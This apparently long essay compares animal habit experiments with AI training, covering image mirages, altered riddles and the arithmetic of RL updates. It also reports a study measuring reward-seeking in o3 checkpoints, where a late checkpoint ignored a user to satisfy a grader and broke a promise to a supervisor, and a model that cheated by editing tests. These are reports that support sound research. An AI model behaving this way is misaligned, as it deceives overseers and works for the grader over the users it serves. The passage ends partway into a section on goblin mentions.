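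| Right and black images | 61.1% | 0.0% |
| Right, black and both kinds of wrong image | 6.1% | 22.2% |

A short period of training on only suitable images more than doubled the mirage rate. The original model had some tendency to decline to answer, and this training almost eliminated it. A similar gap in training led the robot arms to grab whatever was on the table.

The training also transferred poorly. Adding black images to the training mixture stopped mirages on black images, but the mirage rate on wrong images stayed above 90 percent. Training the model to decline unanswerable questions about a suitable image did not make it decline when the image was unsuitable.

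These results support the claim that mirages persist because training doesn't cover missing and mismatched images. They give much less support to the claim that training barely rewards looking at the image. The first stage of TIDE follows from that claim, but on its own it raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 45.0 to 72.6 percent. Adding it to the second stage made almost no difference. The mirage rate was 6.0 percent with both stages and 6.1 percent with the second alone.

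One check suggests that the model trained on all four kinds of image learned more than a habit of declining. When Ahmed and colleagues gradually blurred suitable images, its refusals rose from 22 to 75 percent, so they depended on how clear the image was. The full training also made the model less sensitive to wording. An instruction to answer directly doubled the original model's mirage rate, from 44.7 to 89.9 percent, but raised the trained model's only from 13.9 to 15.6 percent.

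Prompting alone was a poor substitute. When Ahmed and colleagues told the original model to decide first whether the image supported the question, mirages fell to 0.8 percent, but the model also rejected 71 percent of suitable images. Miah and colleagues used different wording, and in their test the same model can't have rejected more than about 31 percent. A tester who asks a model directly whether its input is missing should therefore try several wordings.

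### Riddles without the trick

The same kind of test works for text. A tester can delete a fact that the answer depends on, such as by asking how long a train takes to cover 120 kilometres without giving its speed. The right response is again to point out what is missing. OpenAI ran a related test with impossible coding tasks and found that GPT-5 was less likely than o3 to misreport what it had done.

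Altering a famous riddle is more informative than deleting a fact, because the tester knows in advance which answer a memorised response would give. Moving the bats' tripod was a similar test, because the bats could go to either its old position or its new one.

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) altered 30 riddles in this way. In one of the originals, the solver has to explain how a cowboy can ride into town on Sunday, stay one night and ride out on Sunday. The days don't add up, so the solver has to find another meaning for "Sunday", and the answer is that it's the horse's name.

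In the altered version, the cowboy rides out on Monday, one night after arriving on Sunday, so there is nothing left to explain. A solver that works through the dates will find this, but one that recognises the riddle and repeats its solution will still answer that the horse is called Sunday.

Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every riddle ten times in both versions. A hundred people each answered six riddles.

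| | Right on originals | Right on altered riddles | Looked for a trick in originals | Looked for a trick in altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 82.7% | 49.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | 63.3% | 11.6% |

The response that might persist is looking for a trick. Nobody measured the baseline, which is how often the models or the people look for tricks in ordinary questions. If the baseline is zero for both, the persistence ratio is 0.60 for the models and 0.18 for the people. Higher baselines would lower both ratios.

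The comparison with people is not quite fair. Fascendini and colleagues excluded trials in which a person already knew the riddle, so the people had no memorised answers, while the models often did. Testing people who know the riddles by heart would be useful.

Another objection is that the models are making a sensible inference. Nearly every text that looks like a riddle contains a trick, and someone who asks "How is this possible?" usually has a puzzle in mind. Fascendini and colleagues reply that, either way, the models are not checking whether this particular question needs a trick. That is fair, but it doesn't establish whether the models are inferring or remembering.

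Another test gives some evidence of remembering. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40 percent of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. A general expectation that riddles contain tricks would not predict this difference between riddles. The result is more like that of the rats in the cross-shaped maze, where longer training made the old turn more likely.

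Other studies have found similar errors. For *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), people simplified well-known puzzles and were told to check that large models still got the new version wrong, and to try another change if the models got it right. When Gemini was given a simplified version of a puzzle about people opening and closing 100 lockers, it still gave the original answer, 10. Because the puzzles were selected for causing errors, the set is useful for studying how models fail but not for measuring how often they fail.

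Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, made 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. The best of the 11 models they tested were nearly perfect on the originals and did much worse on the variants. Prompting the models to reason in a more structured way helped, but they still did worse on the variants than on the originals.

Of the nine models in the riddle study, Gemini 3.1 Pro adjusted best, with 91 percent of its answers correct across both versions. Each of the others treated more than a third of the altered riddles as trick questions, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest drops in accuracy. None of the nine is among the strongest models of late 2026. All of them answered with extended reasoning switched off, so the results describe quick first answers. Running the same 30 pairs with reasoning switched on would show whether the models still give the horse answer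 after reasoning about the dates.

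## Changing what the response is worth

In the tests so far, the tester changed what the subject could see, feel or read. A devaluation test instead makes the outcome of the response less valuable. Experimental psychologists usually reserve the word "habit" for a response that doesn't decline immediately when its outcome loses value.

### Pressing a lever for spoiled food

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed the test with rats around 1980. Once a rat has learned to press a lever for sugar pellets, the experimenter removes the lever, gives the rat some pellets, and injects it with lithium chloride. The injection makes the rat ill, so it comes to dislike the pellets. The experimenter then returns the lever, but pressing it no longer produces pellets.

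A single pellet in this last phase could teach the rat that pressing now leads to something nasty. The experimenter also needs a comparison group of rats that had the same training but still like the pellets, because any rat presses less and less when no food comes.

*Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006) describes two early results that seemed to contradict each other. In 1980 Adams trained rats for five days, and those that came to dislike the pellets still pressed the lever as often as the comparison group. In 1981 Adams and Dickinson stopped the training once each rat had earned 100 pellets, and the rats that came to dislike the pellets pressed less.

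Adams compared short and long training in 1982. Some rats earned 100 pellets and others 500, one for every press. He then made half of each group ill so that they would dislike the pellets. The rats that disliked the pellets pressed significantly less than their comparison group if they had earned 100, but about as much if they had earned 500.

Adams then let presses deliver pellets again, and all the rats that had been ill now pressed less than the others, however long their training. So the rats with long training did dislike the pellets, but their dislike had no effect on their pressing until pellets started to arrive.

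### What makes a rat insensitive?

Adams's follow-up experiments count against the idea that the 400 extra presses made pressing a habit. In one of them, rats pressed about as often as the 500-pellet group but earned only 100 pellets. Rats that completed this training in two days still pressed less once they disliked the pellets, but rats that spread it over ten days did not.

In another experiment, some rats earned 100 pellets by pressing the lever and also received nine sessions of free pellets with the lever withdrawn. They became insensitive too, while rats that earned 100 pellets and got no free ones stayed sensitive. Being fed many pellets in the box, even without pressing for them, seems to have partly caused the insensitivity.

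The rule for delivering food also matters. On a ratio schedule, the rat gets a pellet after a certain number of presses, so faster pressing brings more food. On an interval schedule, a press produces a pellet only after some time has passed, so extra presses bring almost no more food. In 1983 Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams trained rats on one schedule or the other for just two sessions of 30 pellets each. The rats on interval schedules were already insensitive to the change in the pellets' value, but those on ratio schedules were not.

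Dickinson proposed that insensitivity to the food's value depends on what the rat can still observe about its pressing, and that the amount of training matters only indirectly. A rat in early training presses erratically, and its food varies with its effort. A practised rat presses at a steady rate, so it no longer experiences what happens when it presses more or less. Nelson's experiments supported this. His rats became insensitive as their pressing settled down, and when he disrupted well-practised rats by changing the schedule or the size of the reward, they were sensitive to the food's value despite their long training.

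This may also explain some awkward results from Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla, who taught rats more than one response for more than one reward. The rats remained sensitive to changes in a reward's value after extended training, and in one experiment extra training even made them more sensitive. Dickinson replied that an animal that switches between responses keeps experiencing the connection between each response and its reward.

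Later experiments have made the amount of training look like an even poorer predictor:

- In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats pressed for alcohol on a ratio schedule for at least 100 sessions. They still pressed less if they had just had alcohol.
- *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* reports the reverse of the usual order on an interval schedule. Rats were insensitive after two sessions and after eight, but sensitive after sixteen.
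- In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, a lever slid into the cage at the start of every trial. Thirteen rats were sensitive after one session but quickly became insensitive with further training, perhaps because the arriving lever was such a conspicuous cue.

Rats whose pressing has become insensitive to the food's value still know what the lever is for. In 2003, Coutureau and Killcross temporarily inactivated the infralimbic cortex, a small region near the front of the brain, in overtrained rats. Their pressing became sensitive to the food's value again, so they must have kept the knowledge even when it wasn't controlling the response. Zhang and colleagues found something similar in the robot policy π0.5. When they cut its direct pathway, it began to reach for objects that it had already been able to locate.

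### Five attempts to overtrain people

The effect has been much harder to find in people. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported it in 31 volunteers who pressed keys for snacks. After eating their fill of one snack, those with three days of training kept pressing for it, while those with one day pressed less. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce the effect.

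| Task | People | Training compared | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per cue | Experimenter disconnected one electrode |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per cue | Experimenter removed one earpiece |
| Press a key for coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per cue | Some coins now cost points |
| Press a key for snacks, New York | 64 | 1 or 3 days | People ate one snack until they wanted no more |
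| Press a key for snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | 1 or 3 days | People ate one snack until they wanted no more |

Most people adjusted at once. In the shock task, responses to the cue for the disconnected electrode fell by 74 percent on average, compared with 2 percent for the cue that still threatened a shock. The noise task came closest to showing an effect of training, but the people with the most practice did no worse than those with the least.

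The New York experiment closely copied Tricomi's procedure. During training, the one-day group pressed about 1,900 times on average and the three-day group about 8,600 times. In the test, pressing for the snack they had just eaten fell from its rate at the end of training by 0.24 presses a second in the one-day group and 0.40 in the three-day group. Pressing for the other snack rose by 0.42 and 0.44, respectively. If anything, the group with more training adjusted its pressing more.

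These results don't prove that repetition has no effect on people. In the coin task and the New York experiment, the data were only about four times as probable if training made no difference to how people adjusted as they were if it did. Three days is also a short time. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* also found no effect of repetition, and suggests that a measurable change may take weeks or months. Participants in that research did report that their responses felt more automatic after more practice. Watching someone disconnect an electrode from their wrist also strongly prompts people to think about what they are doing, and rats get no such prompt.

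Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) tried a different test in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*. They reversed the connection between response and reward, so that responding prevented the reward. This test did not reveal habits either.

A positive result can also mislead. Someone who still likes the snack somewhat after eating a bowl of it has a good reason to keep pressing. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that incomplete devaluation leads researchers to mistake such purposeful actions for habits. Adams guarded against this by bringing the pellets back at the end, and de Wit and colleagues did so by asking people how much they wanted each snack.

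Even after a complete devaluation, continued responding could reflect either a strong habit or a weakened ability to act on goals, because the test measures the balance between the two. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder more often keep responding for an outcome that no longer matters, and some researchers have attributed this to unusually strong habits. De Wit and colleagues point out that a weakened ability to act on goals would produce the same result, and their own failures make that explanation more plausible.

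### Stored values and consulted consequences

In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan gave the standard computational account of the rat results. They described two kinds of learner, which differ in what they store.

Suppose a rat can press a lever for a pellet worth 1 or pull a chain for sugar water worth 0.6, and always chooses the action with the higher value. The first learner keeps a single number for each action and adjusts it after every try:

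new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward received − old value)

If the lever's value starts at 0, it reaches 0.41 after five rewarded presses and 0.995 after fifty. With enough practice, the chain's value settles at about 0.6. The experimenter then makes the pellets sickening, so each is now worth −1. (*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* uses the same figures, 1 and then −1, in a simulation of the rat experiments.) Because the rat falls ill without pressing anything, the formula leaves the stored values at 0.995 and 0.6, and the learner goes on pressing the lever.

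The second learner stores what each action leads to and works out the value only when it needs to choose:

value of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome after that action × what the outcome is worth now)

For the lever this gives 1 × (−1) = −1, and for the chain 1 × 0.6 = 0.6, so this learner pulls the chain at the first opportunity. Researchers call the first method model-free and the second model-based, because the second uses a model of the consequences.

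A comparison group is necessary because a model-free learner gives up on the lever whether or not the pellets have become sickening. Each press that brings nothing multiplies the lever's stored value by 0.9, so after five presses it drops below the chain's, at the same rate in both groups. The experimenter withholds the pellets because the learner would otherwise learn from the sickening ones directly, and three presses would be enough to bring the lever's value below the chain's. Learning of this kind is how Adams's overtrained rats could ignore their dislike of the pellets at first and still press less once the pellets came back.

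Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that the brain runs both methods and relies on whichever currently gives the less uncertain estimate. After a few presses, the animal has learned that the lever delivers pellets, but the stored value of 0.41 is still far too low. After long training, the stored value is accurate, while working out consequences step by step still takes effort and introduces errors, so control passes to the stored values. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off* also takes time into account, since looking up a number is faster than planning.

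This explains the difference between 100 and 500 pellets well, but the effect of Adams's free pellets is harder to explain. The rats that received them had no more rewarded presses than the rats that stayed sensitive, so their stored value for the lever should have been no more accurate. The effect of spreading the same training over ten days poses a similar problem. The distinction between the two kinds of learner is still useful, but the account of when one takes over from the other is incomplete.

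### Devaluation and frozen weights

Many artificial agents literally store values in the sense above. DQN, the early Atari algorithm, trains a network to estimate the future score for each possible button press, and the agent generally presses the button with the highest estimate. If a tester froze the network's weights and then made a coin subtract ten points instead of adding ten, the agent would collect the coin exactly as before.

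The same is true of PPO, which learns the probabilities of actions directly. The agent would fail this test even after a short training run, so the failure wouldn't show that long training had produced a habit. By contrast, a program that plans ahead by calculating the score of each possible future would change its behaviour as soon as the tester edited the calculation.

A fair test must let the policy find out what the outcome is now worth. A game could show two foods and a gauge with the current value of each. The designer would vary the gauge early in training until the agent reliably went for the better food, then hold it steady, briefly for some agents and for a very long time for others. The designer would then freeze the weights and reverse the gauge. If only the agents with the long steady period kept going to the food that used to be better, that would be a machine version of Adams's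 result.

Language models make this easier, because a tester can tell them what earns a reward. In one example, a user asked a late training version of OpenAI's o3 for an odd number, but stray data in the prompt showed that a grader, the automatic process that scores a model's answers, was rewarding even ones. The model disregarded the user and tried to satisfy the grader. But models can also recognise such a statement as a test. GPT-5.5 did so when a prompt described a grader and users who preferred different coding styles, and it submitted code in the style the users preferred.

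### Teaching a model opposite beliefs

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way around the problem. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wanted to measure reward-seeking, which they define as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They changed that belief through further training, so that nothing in the prompt would reveal the test.

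The researchers first had a language model write thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts about, for example, a grader that favours one way of writing Python code. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show a model acting on it, because a model trained on such examples might simply imitate them. Training on these documents resembles the middle phase of the rat experiment, in which the animal learns about the pellets without touching the lever.

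Teaching the model about the grader alone did not work. A model might adopt the grader's style because it infers that users like it too, and in early trials the behaviour changed by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. Højmark and colleagues therefore set two parties against each other. In one copy of the model, they instilled the belief that the grader *G* prefers a feature *f* and a second party *D*, such as the users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. In another copy they reversed the two preferences. They then compared how often each copy's answers had the feature:

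grader gap = rate of *f* (G wants f, D wants the opposite) − rate of *f* (G wants the opposite, D wants f)

A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 1, and one that always follows the other party has a gap of −1. The researchers mostly report the gap in log-odds, replacing each rate *p* with ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) before subtracting. Without this step, a feature that is already very common or very rare can hide a real effect.

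They applied the method to four checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. The checkpoints came from an o3 run that used reinforcement learning to improve abilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint they trained 36 more copies, covering three points of coding style and every pairing of four parties. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from the early checkpoint to the late one, whichever party the grader was paired with. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The rise was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed in the other two.

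In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The last column here is calculated from the published percentages.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
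|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify a report, gave the same pattern.

Højmark and colleagues checked the measure on models whose preferences they already knew. They trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On the other three sets of tasks, it put the grader slightly ahead of the users even for the version trained to please users, possibly because that training had not worked very well. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the same model that learned to cheat on coding tests by editing them. On one point of style, that version's average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for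 the original.

The o3 trend is the opposite of what Adams found in rats, whose pressing became less sensitive to its outcome with more training. Dickinson's explanation of the rats' behavior may account for the difference. The rats got every pellet by the same press in the same box, so they had little reason to keep track of what produced food. Reinforcement learning on a large model covers many kinds of task, and what earns a high score differs between them. Højmark and colleagues make the related point that working out what the grader rewards is useful across many environments. But they studied a single training run, and nobody has varied the number of tasks while holding the amount of training constant.

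A more basic difference from the rat experiment is that Adams made the pellet worthless and left its connection to the lever intact, whereas Højmark and colleagues changed the model's belief about which behaviour earns the reward, not the reward's value. Their test is closer to one that Dickinson and colleagues ran in 1998, in which pressing one of two levers delayed a delivery of sugar water. Rats that had earned 120 pellets on each lever learned to press the one that caused the delay less. Rats that had earned 360 on each pressed both levers equally. But the rats had to discover the new arrangement by pressing, whereas the models learned about theirs in advance.

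### What a gap of zero would mean

Suppose two copies of a model, with opposite beliefs about the grader, both use double quotation marks in 70 percent of their programs, so the gap is zero. The model may have a coding habit that nobody's preferences affect. It may also give the grader and the other party equal weight, or follow some third authority that the documents didn't mention. Or it may not have recalled the documents while writing code.

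The last possibility is serious. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training method many times before they got reliable results, and models that could state the new belief when asked did not always apply it in a task. They accept that a null result with an unfamiliar model could just reflect a poor set-up. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe the same problem in people, where a failed devaluation looks like a habit.

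A small gap doesn't show rigidity either. The two copies of the early o3 checkpoint, which were given different beliefs, differed by only 16 points, but both broke their promise much less often than the checkpoint had before it was trained on the documents. Subtracting one copy's rate from the other's cancels out this shared change. The researchers suspect that training on so much text about honesty made both copies more honest.

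To show that the response is a habit, a tester would need evidence that the belief was active when the response occurred. The same two copies might follow the grader in some other respect within the same program, or the model might mention the grader's preference in its written reasoning just before using the old style. The tester should also compare models with different amounts of practice at that style, as Adams did with his 100 and 500 pellets. A zero gap that appeared only after long practice would be much stronger evidence of habit than a single zero gap.

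A large gap, such as the 78-point one, also has two possible explanations. The late o3 checkpoint may do what the grader wants in order to get the reward, or it may have practised satisfying graders for so long that it now does so whether or not a reward follows. A true devaluation test could separate the two. The tester would teach both copies that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, and that the users prefer loops. One copy would also learn that developers discard the grader's scores on a certain kind of task, so the grader's approval there is worth nothing. If that copy went back to writing loops on those tasks, it had been working for the reward. If it kept writing comprehensions, and checks confirmed that it knew the scores didn't count, it would be behaving like Adams's overtrained rats, which kept pressing for pellets they no longer wanted.

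## Withdrawing the reward and training on

A devaluation test ends before the subject can learn anything new about the response, whereas in an extinction test the subject keeps practising and learning without the reward.

How long the response takes to fade depends heavily on the earlier training. Animals rewarded on only some tries usually keep responding for longer than animals rewarded on every try. Hilton (1967) calls this partial reinforcement effect common and easy to replicate, although most of the evidence comes from experiments in which the animal had to do something for its reward. A plausible reason is that an animal used to unrewarded tries needs more of them to learn that the rewards have stopped.

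### Old responses in new surroundings

An extinguished response can return without any new reward. Carr and Watson's rats hit the same walls again after a night's rest, which is close to what psychologists call spontaneous recovery. A change of surroundings can also bring a response back, an effect called renewal. The American psychologist Mark Bouton has studied it since the late 1970s.

*Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* describes the simplest design, known as ABA. Rats learn to fear a signal in box A, lose the fear in box B, where the signal comes without shocks, then return to box A. A control group spends all three stages in one box. The rats that change boxes become afraid again back in A. In an experiment by Bouton and Ricker, the boxes differed in their floor bars, walls, smell, and arrangement of levers and food cups.

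Renewal occurs with rewards too. In *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding*, rats learned to respond to a signal for alcohol or sugar, then lost the response in different surroundings. When the experimenters tested them in both places without a reward, 19 of 23 rats responded more in the original one.

In a simple case of the Rescorla–Wagner model, a standard equation for conditioning, a response can disappear in one place and survive in another. The animal's expectation of a reward is the sum of two strengths, one for the signal and one for the surroundings, and every surprise changes both by the same amount.

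- After training in A, the signal and box A each have a strength of 0.5, so the animal expects a full reward of 1.
- In B, the expectation starts at 0.5, from the signal alone. Extinction takes away 0.25 from each part, leaving the signal at 0.25 and box B at −0.25. The total is 0 and the response stops.
- Back in A, the total is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, so most of the response returns.

Half of the unlearning is tied to box B, so it has no effect once the animal leaves that box. In an unfamiliar box C, the total would be only 0.25. If extinction had taken place in box A, both strengths would have dropped to zero, and moving the animal to another box could not revive the response.

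This last prediction held for the alcohol and sugar rats, which showed no renewal when they moved to a new place after training and extinction in a single place. It did not hold for the rats in *Conditional Control of Instrumental Avoidance by Context Following Extinction*, which had learned to run between compartments to avoid a shock. They averaged 4.3 responses outside the extinction surroundings and 3.2 inside them, and the difference was about as large whichever way the experimenters had arranged the boxes.

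Renewal can also wear off. In *Emergence of complex dynamics of choice*, pigeons went through repeated extinction sessions. The old response came back in only some of them, and it came back less as the sessions went on.

This fits Lorenz's suspicion that later learning covers a practised movement without erasing it. A tester who measures extinction in only one setting may therefore miss a response that is still intact in another.

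### Dogs that kept jumping

In 1953 Richard Solomon, Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne described a response that hardly extinguished. They trained dogs in a box divided in two by a barrier. When a signal came on, a dog had ten seconds to jump the barrier or receive a very strong shock through the floor. After a few shocks, the dogs jumped in time on nearly every trial.

The experimenters then switched off the shock but kept giving the signal ten times a day. After 200 trials, the dogs were still jumping, if anything faster than before. The experimenters tried blocking the way with a sheet of glass on some trials, so that a dog had to stay and find that no shock came. They also tried giving a shock on the far side of the barrier, so that jumping led to the shock it used to prevent. Neither measure alone stopped most of the dogs, and some of those shocked for jumping began to jump sooner. Only using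 both measures together reliably stopped the jumping.

The dogs had very little evidence that anything had changed, so their continued jumping is weak evidence of an unusually stubborn habit. A dog that jumped felt no shock, both before and after the experimenters switched the shock off, so only a dog that stayed put could have discovered the difference.

According to a theory proposed by O. Hobart Mowrer, the dogs were still receiving a reward. The signal frightens the dog, jumping relieves the fear, and the relief rewards the jump. But the fear should fade over 200 signals without a shock. Solomon and Wynne answered a year later that a dog that jumps within a second or two leaves before it feels much fear, so the fear has no chance to extinguish. This explanation preserves the theory but makes it harder to test.

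### A learner that stores values

Whether a machine's response outlasts its reward depends to a surprising degree on the algorithm that trains it. The simplest case is the learner from the last section that keeps one number for each action:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here *Q* is the stored value, *r* the reward received and α the learning rate, the fraction of each surprise that the learner takes in. Without a reward, *r* is 0 and the rule becomes Q ← (1 − α)Q. After *n* unrewarded trials the value is therefore:

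Q after n trials = (1 − α)ⁿ × Q at the start

If a response has a stored value of 1, a rival action reliably yields a reward of 0.3, and the learning rate α is 0.1, the response's value falls to 0.314 after eleven unrewarded trials and 0.282 after twelve. A learner that always picks the higher-valued action therefore switches on the thirteenth. If the weights are frozen, α is zero, so the value stays at 1 and the learner never switches.

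The learner updates only the values of responses it tries, so once it abandons the old response, that response's value stays at 0.282. If the rival response then stops producing reward too, a single failure lowers the rival's value to 0.27, and the learner returns to the old response. So even this simple learner can bring back an abandoned response without any new reward for it.

But it gets the partial reinforcement effect backwards. If only half of the training trials had earned a reward, the stored value would have settled at around 0.5 and dropped below 0.3 after about five unrewarded trials. Animals rewarded half the time should therefore give up sooner than those rewarded every time, but they usually give up later. So a tester should not expect a machine's extinction curve to match an animal's just because both learn from reward.

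The same rule can reproduce the dogs' persistence without any fear. Suppose staying put has a stored value of −1, because of past shocks, and jumping has a value of −0.1, because it takes effort. The learner always jumps, so it never updates the value of staying. It keeps jumping forever, even though the shock is gone and its learning rate is still 0.1.

The learner can stop jumping only if it sometimes stays put by chance. Each time it stays and nothing happens, the stored value of −1 shrinks by a tenth, and after 22 such trials it is smaller than the cost of jumping. A learner that stays put at random on 15 percent of trials would need about 150 trials, and one that does so on 5 percent would need 440. The sheet of glass gave the dogs this same experience but seldom worked alone, which suggests that the formula leaves out something that affected the dogs.

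### A learner that stores probabilities

The algorithms behind most language models, including PPO, belong to the policy-gradient family. They make an action more or less probable without first having to store a value for it. Suppose a policy makes the old response with probability *p* and a rival response otherwise. The network controls *p* through a number θ, which is the log-odds of the old response:

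θ = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

After each try, the basic algorithm changes θ by the learning rate, times the reward, times the slope of the log-probability of whatever the policy just did. That slope is 1 − p for the old response and −p for the rival. The policy makes the old response on a share *p* of its tries and the rival on a share 1 − p, so the average change is:

average change in θ = α[p × r_old × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × r_rival × (−p)]

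= α × p(1 − p) × (r_old − r_rival)

If both responses now earn the same reward, the last bracket is zero and so is the average change, whether that reward is zero or the maximum. A policy that makes the old response 99 percent of the time therefore has no tendency to stop, however long training continues.

Individual updates may still change the probability of the trained response. If both responses earn a point, each update makes the response the policy just gave slightly more likely, so the probability can wander even though the updates average to zero. Engineers usually subtract the average reward before each update, which removes most of this wandering. If both responses earn zero and the algorithm subtracts nothing, every update is zero.

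When the rival response earns more reward, the old response declines, but the factor p(1 − p) makes the decline slow to start. The factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.0099 when p is 0.99, about 25 times smaller. At p = 0.99, the policy tries the rival only once in a hundred attempts, so it rarely gets to learn that the rival is better.

Adding up these pushes gives the time the old response takes to fall to half of all tries. The times in the table are for a rival response that earns one point more reward than the old one, with a learning rate of 0.1.

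| Old response at the start | Size of the push, p(1 − p) | Average updates until it drops to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.09 | about 130 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | about 1,080 |
| 99.9% | 0.000999 | about 10,100 |

Each further nine in the probability of the trained response (from 0.99 to 0.999, for example) requires nearly ten times as much retraining. A policy-gradient learner would show this pattern even if it had picked up each response a minute ago, provided the probability was already that high, though someone who saw only the behaviour might call it a habit that strengthens with practice. In the stored-value learner, extra practice makes almost no difference once the value is near 1.

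Group relative policy optimisation, a common method for training language models, differs from this simple case. It samples several answers to the same prompt and divides each answer's advantage over the group average by the spread of the group's scores. With large groups, this changes the factor to the square root of p(1 − p), so the push is only about five times weaker when p is 99 percent than when it is 50 percent. But if p is 99 percent and each group has only eight answers, about 92 percent of the groups would contain no rival, and the policy would learn nothing about the rival from them.

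Engineers often add a bonus for entropy, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied. With a bonus of strength β, the average change becomes:

α × p(1 − p) × [(r_old − r_rival) − βθ]

Once the two rewards are equal, only −βθ remains in the bracket. This term pushes θ towards zero, where the policy makes each response half the time. So an entropy bonus can extinguish a response that the reward alone would have left in place, although the factor p(1 − p) still slows the change at first.

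A drift penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model, usually the one that training started from. It replaces βθ with β(θ − θ_ref), where θ_ref is the log-odds of the response in the reference model. After the reward is withdrawn, the policy returns to the reference model's behavior. The penalty therefore removes the response if the reference model rarely made it, but preserves it if the reference model had already learned it from its own training data.

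### Extinction and renewal in small networks

Walther, Diekmann and colleagues (2021), in *Context-dependent extinction learning emerging from raw sensory inputs*, ran the ABA design on a simulated robot. The robot learned with DQN, an early algorithm for playing Atari games, and its network was tiny by present standards, with four hidden layers of 64 units.

The robot started at the foot of a T-shaped maze and received a strip of camera image 30 pixels wide. Under red light, the reward was ten points higher in the left arm than in the right. After 300 trials the light turned white and the extra reward stopped. After another 300 the red light came back, still without the extra reward. The colour in the image was the robot's only indication that its surroundings had changed.

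For about 50 trials under white light, the robot kept turning left as reliably as before, then gradually did so less often. It started turning left again when the red light returned, but this response also faded over the last 300 trials.

Walther and colleagues traced the renewal to experience replay. DQN stores its recent experiences in a memory and trains on random samples of them. A robot whose memory held 5,000 experiences still had rewarded runs under red light stored while it was collecting unrewarded ones under white light. Training on both led the upper layers of its network to represent the two lights differently, which they had not done at the end of the first stage. A robot whose memory held only 150 soon lost the red-light runs. Its left turns stopped sooner, and they did not come back, because the new training had overwritten the old.

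The renewal score is the number of left turns early in the last stage divided by the number late in extinction, minus 1. The robot with the large memory scored 0.59 and the one with the small memory scored −0.14. In the rat experiment that the simulation imitated, untreated rats scored 1.08, and rats given a drug that alters learning in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, scored 0.45. The simulation reproduced the direction of the difference between the two groups of rats, but the treated rats still showed some renewal and the robot with the small memory showed none.

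The experimenters removed the reward from the maze, but it remained in the training data held in the replay memory. The robot with the large memory kept learning from rewarded left turns long after the last one had happened, which probably explains part of its slow extinction.

In a harder maze, the robot lost 20 points for entering a certain zone. It learned to go around the zone and kept doing so for a while after the penalty was removed, but by the end of the stage it was taking the shorter route through. The dogs never stopped avoiding. The difference may be due to ε, the share of steps on which the robot moves at random, which was set to 0.3. When Walther and colleagues made ε small, the robot kept to its learned path and extinction largely failed, as we would expect from the arithmetic about staying put.

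Kappel and Cheng (2025), in *Global remapping emerges as the mechanism for renewal of context-dependent behavior*, found renewal again in a more detailed maze with 238 positions. They added the control that Bouton's design calls for, keeping the light the same throughout, and found that extinction occurred but the response did not return. Many units in the network were active only at particular places, much like the place cells in a rat's hippocampus. Their pattern of activity changed under the new light and largely returned when the old light was restored. Renewal again depended strongly on replay.

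A trial counted as the old response if the agent entered the left arm within 50 steps. Agents slowed down just after the reward stopped, so the count dropped sharply even though they still preferred the left arm. Speed and choice of arm can extinguish at different rates, so a tester should record both.

### The goblins

The best-documented case of a large language model's habit spreading beyond the setting in which it was rewarded is in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). It explains why the company's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures so often, mostly in metaphors.

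OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI was checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch and "gremlin" by 52 percent, but nobody found this very alarming.

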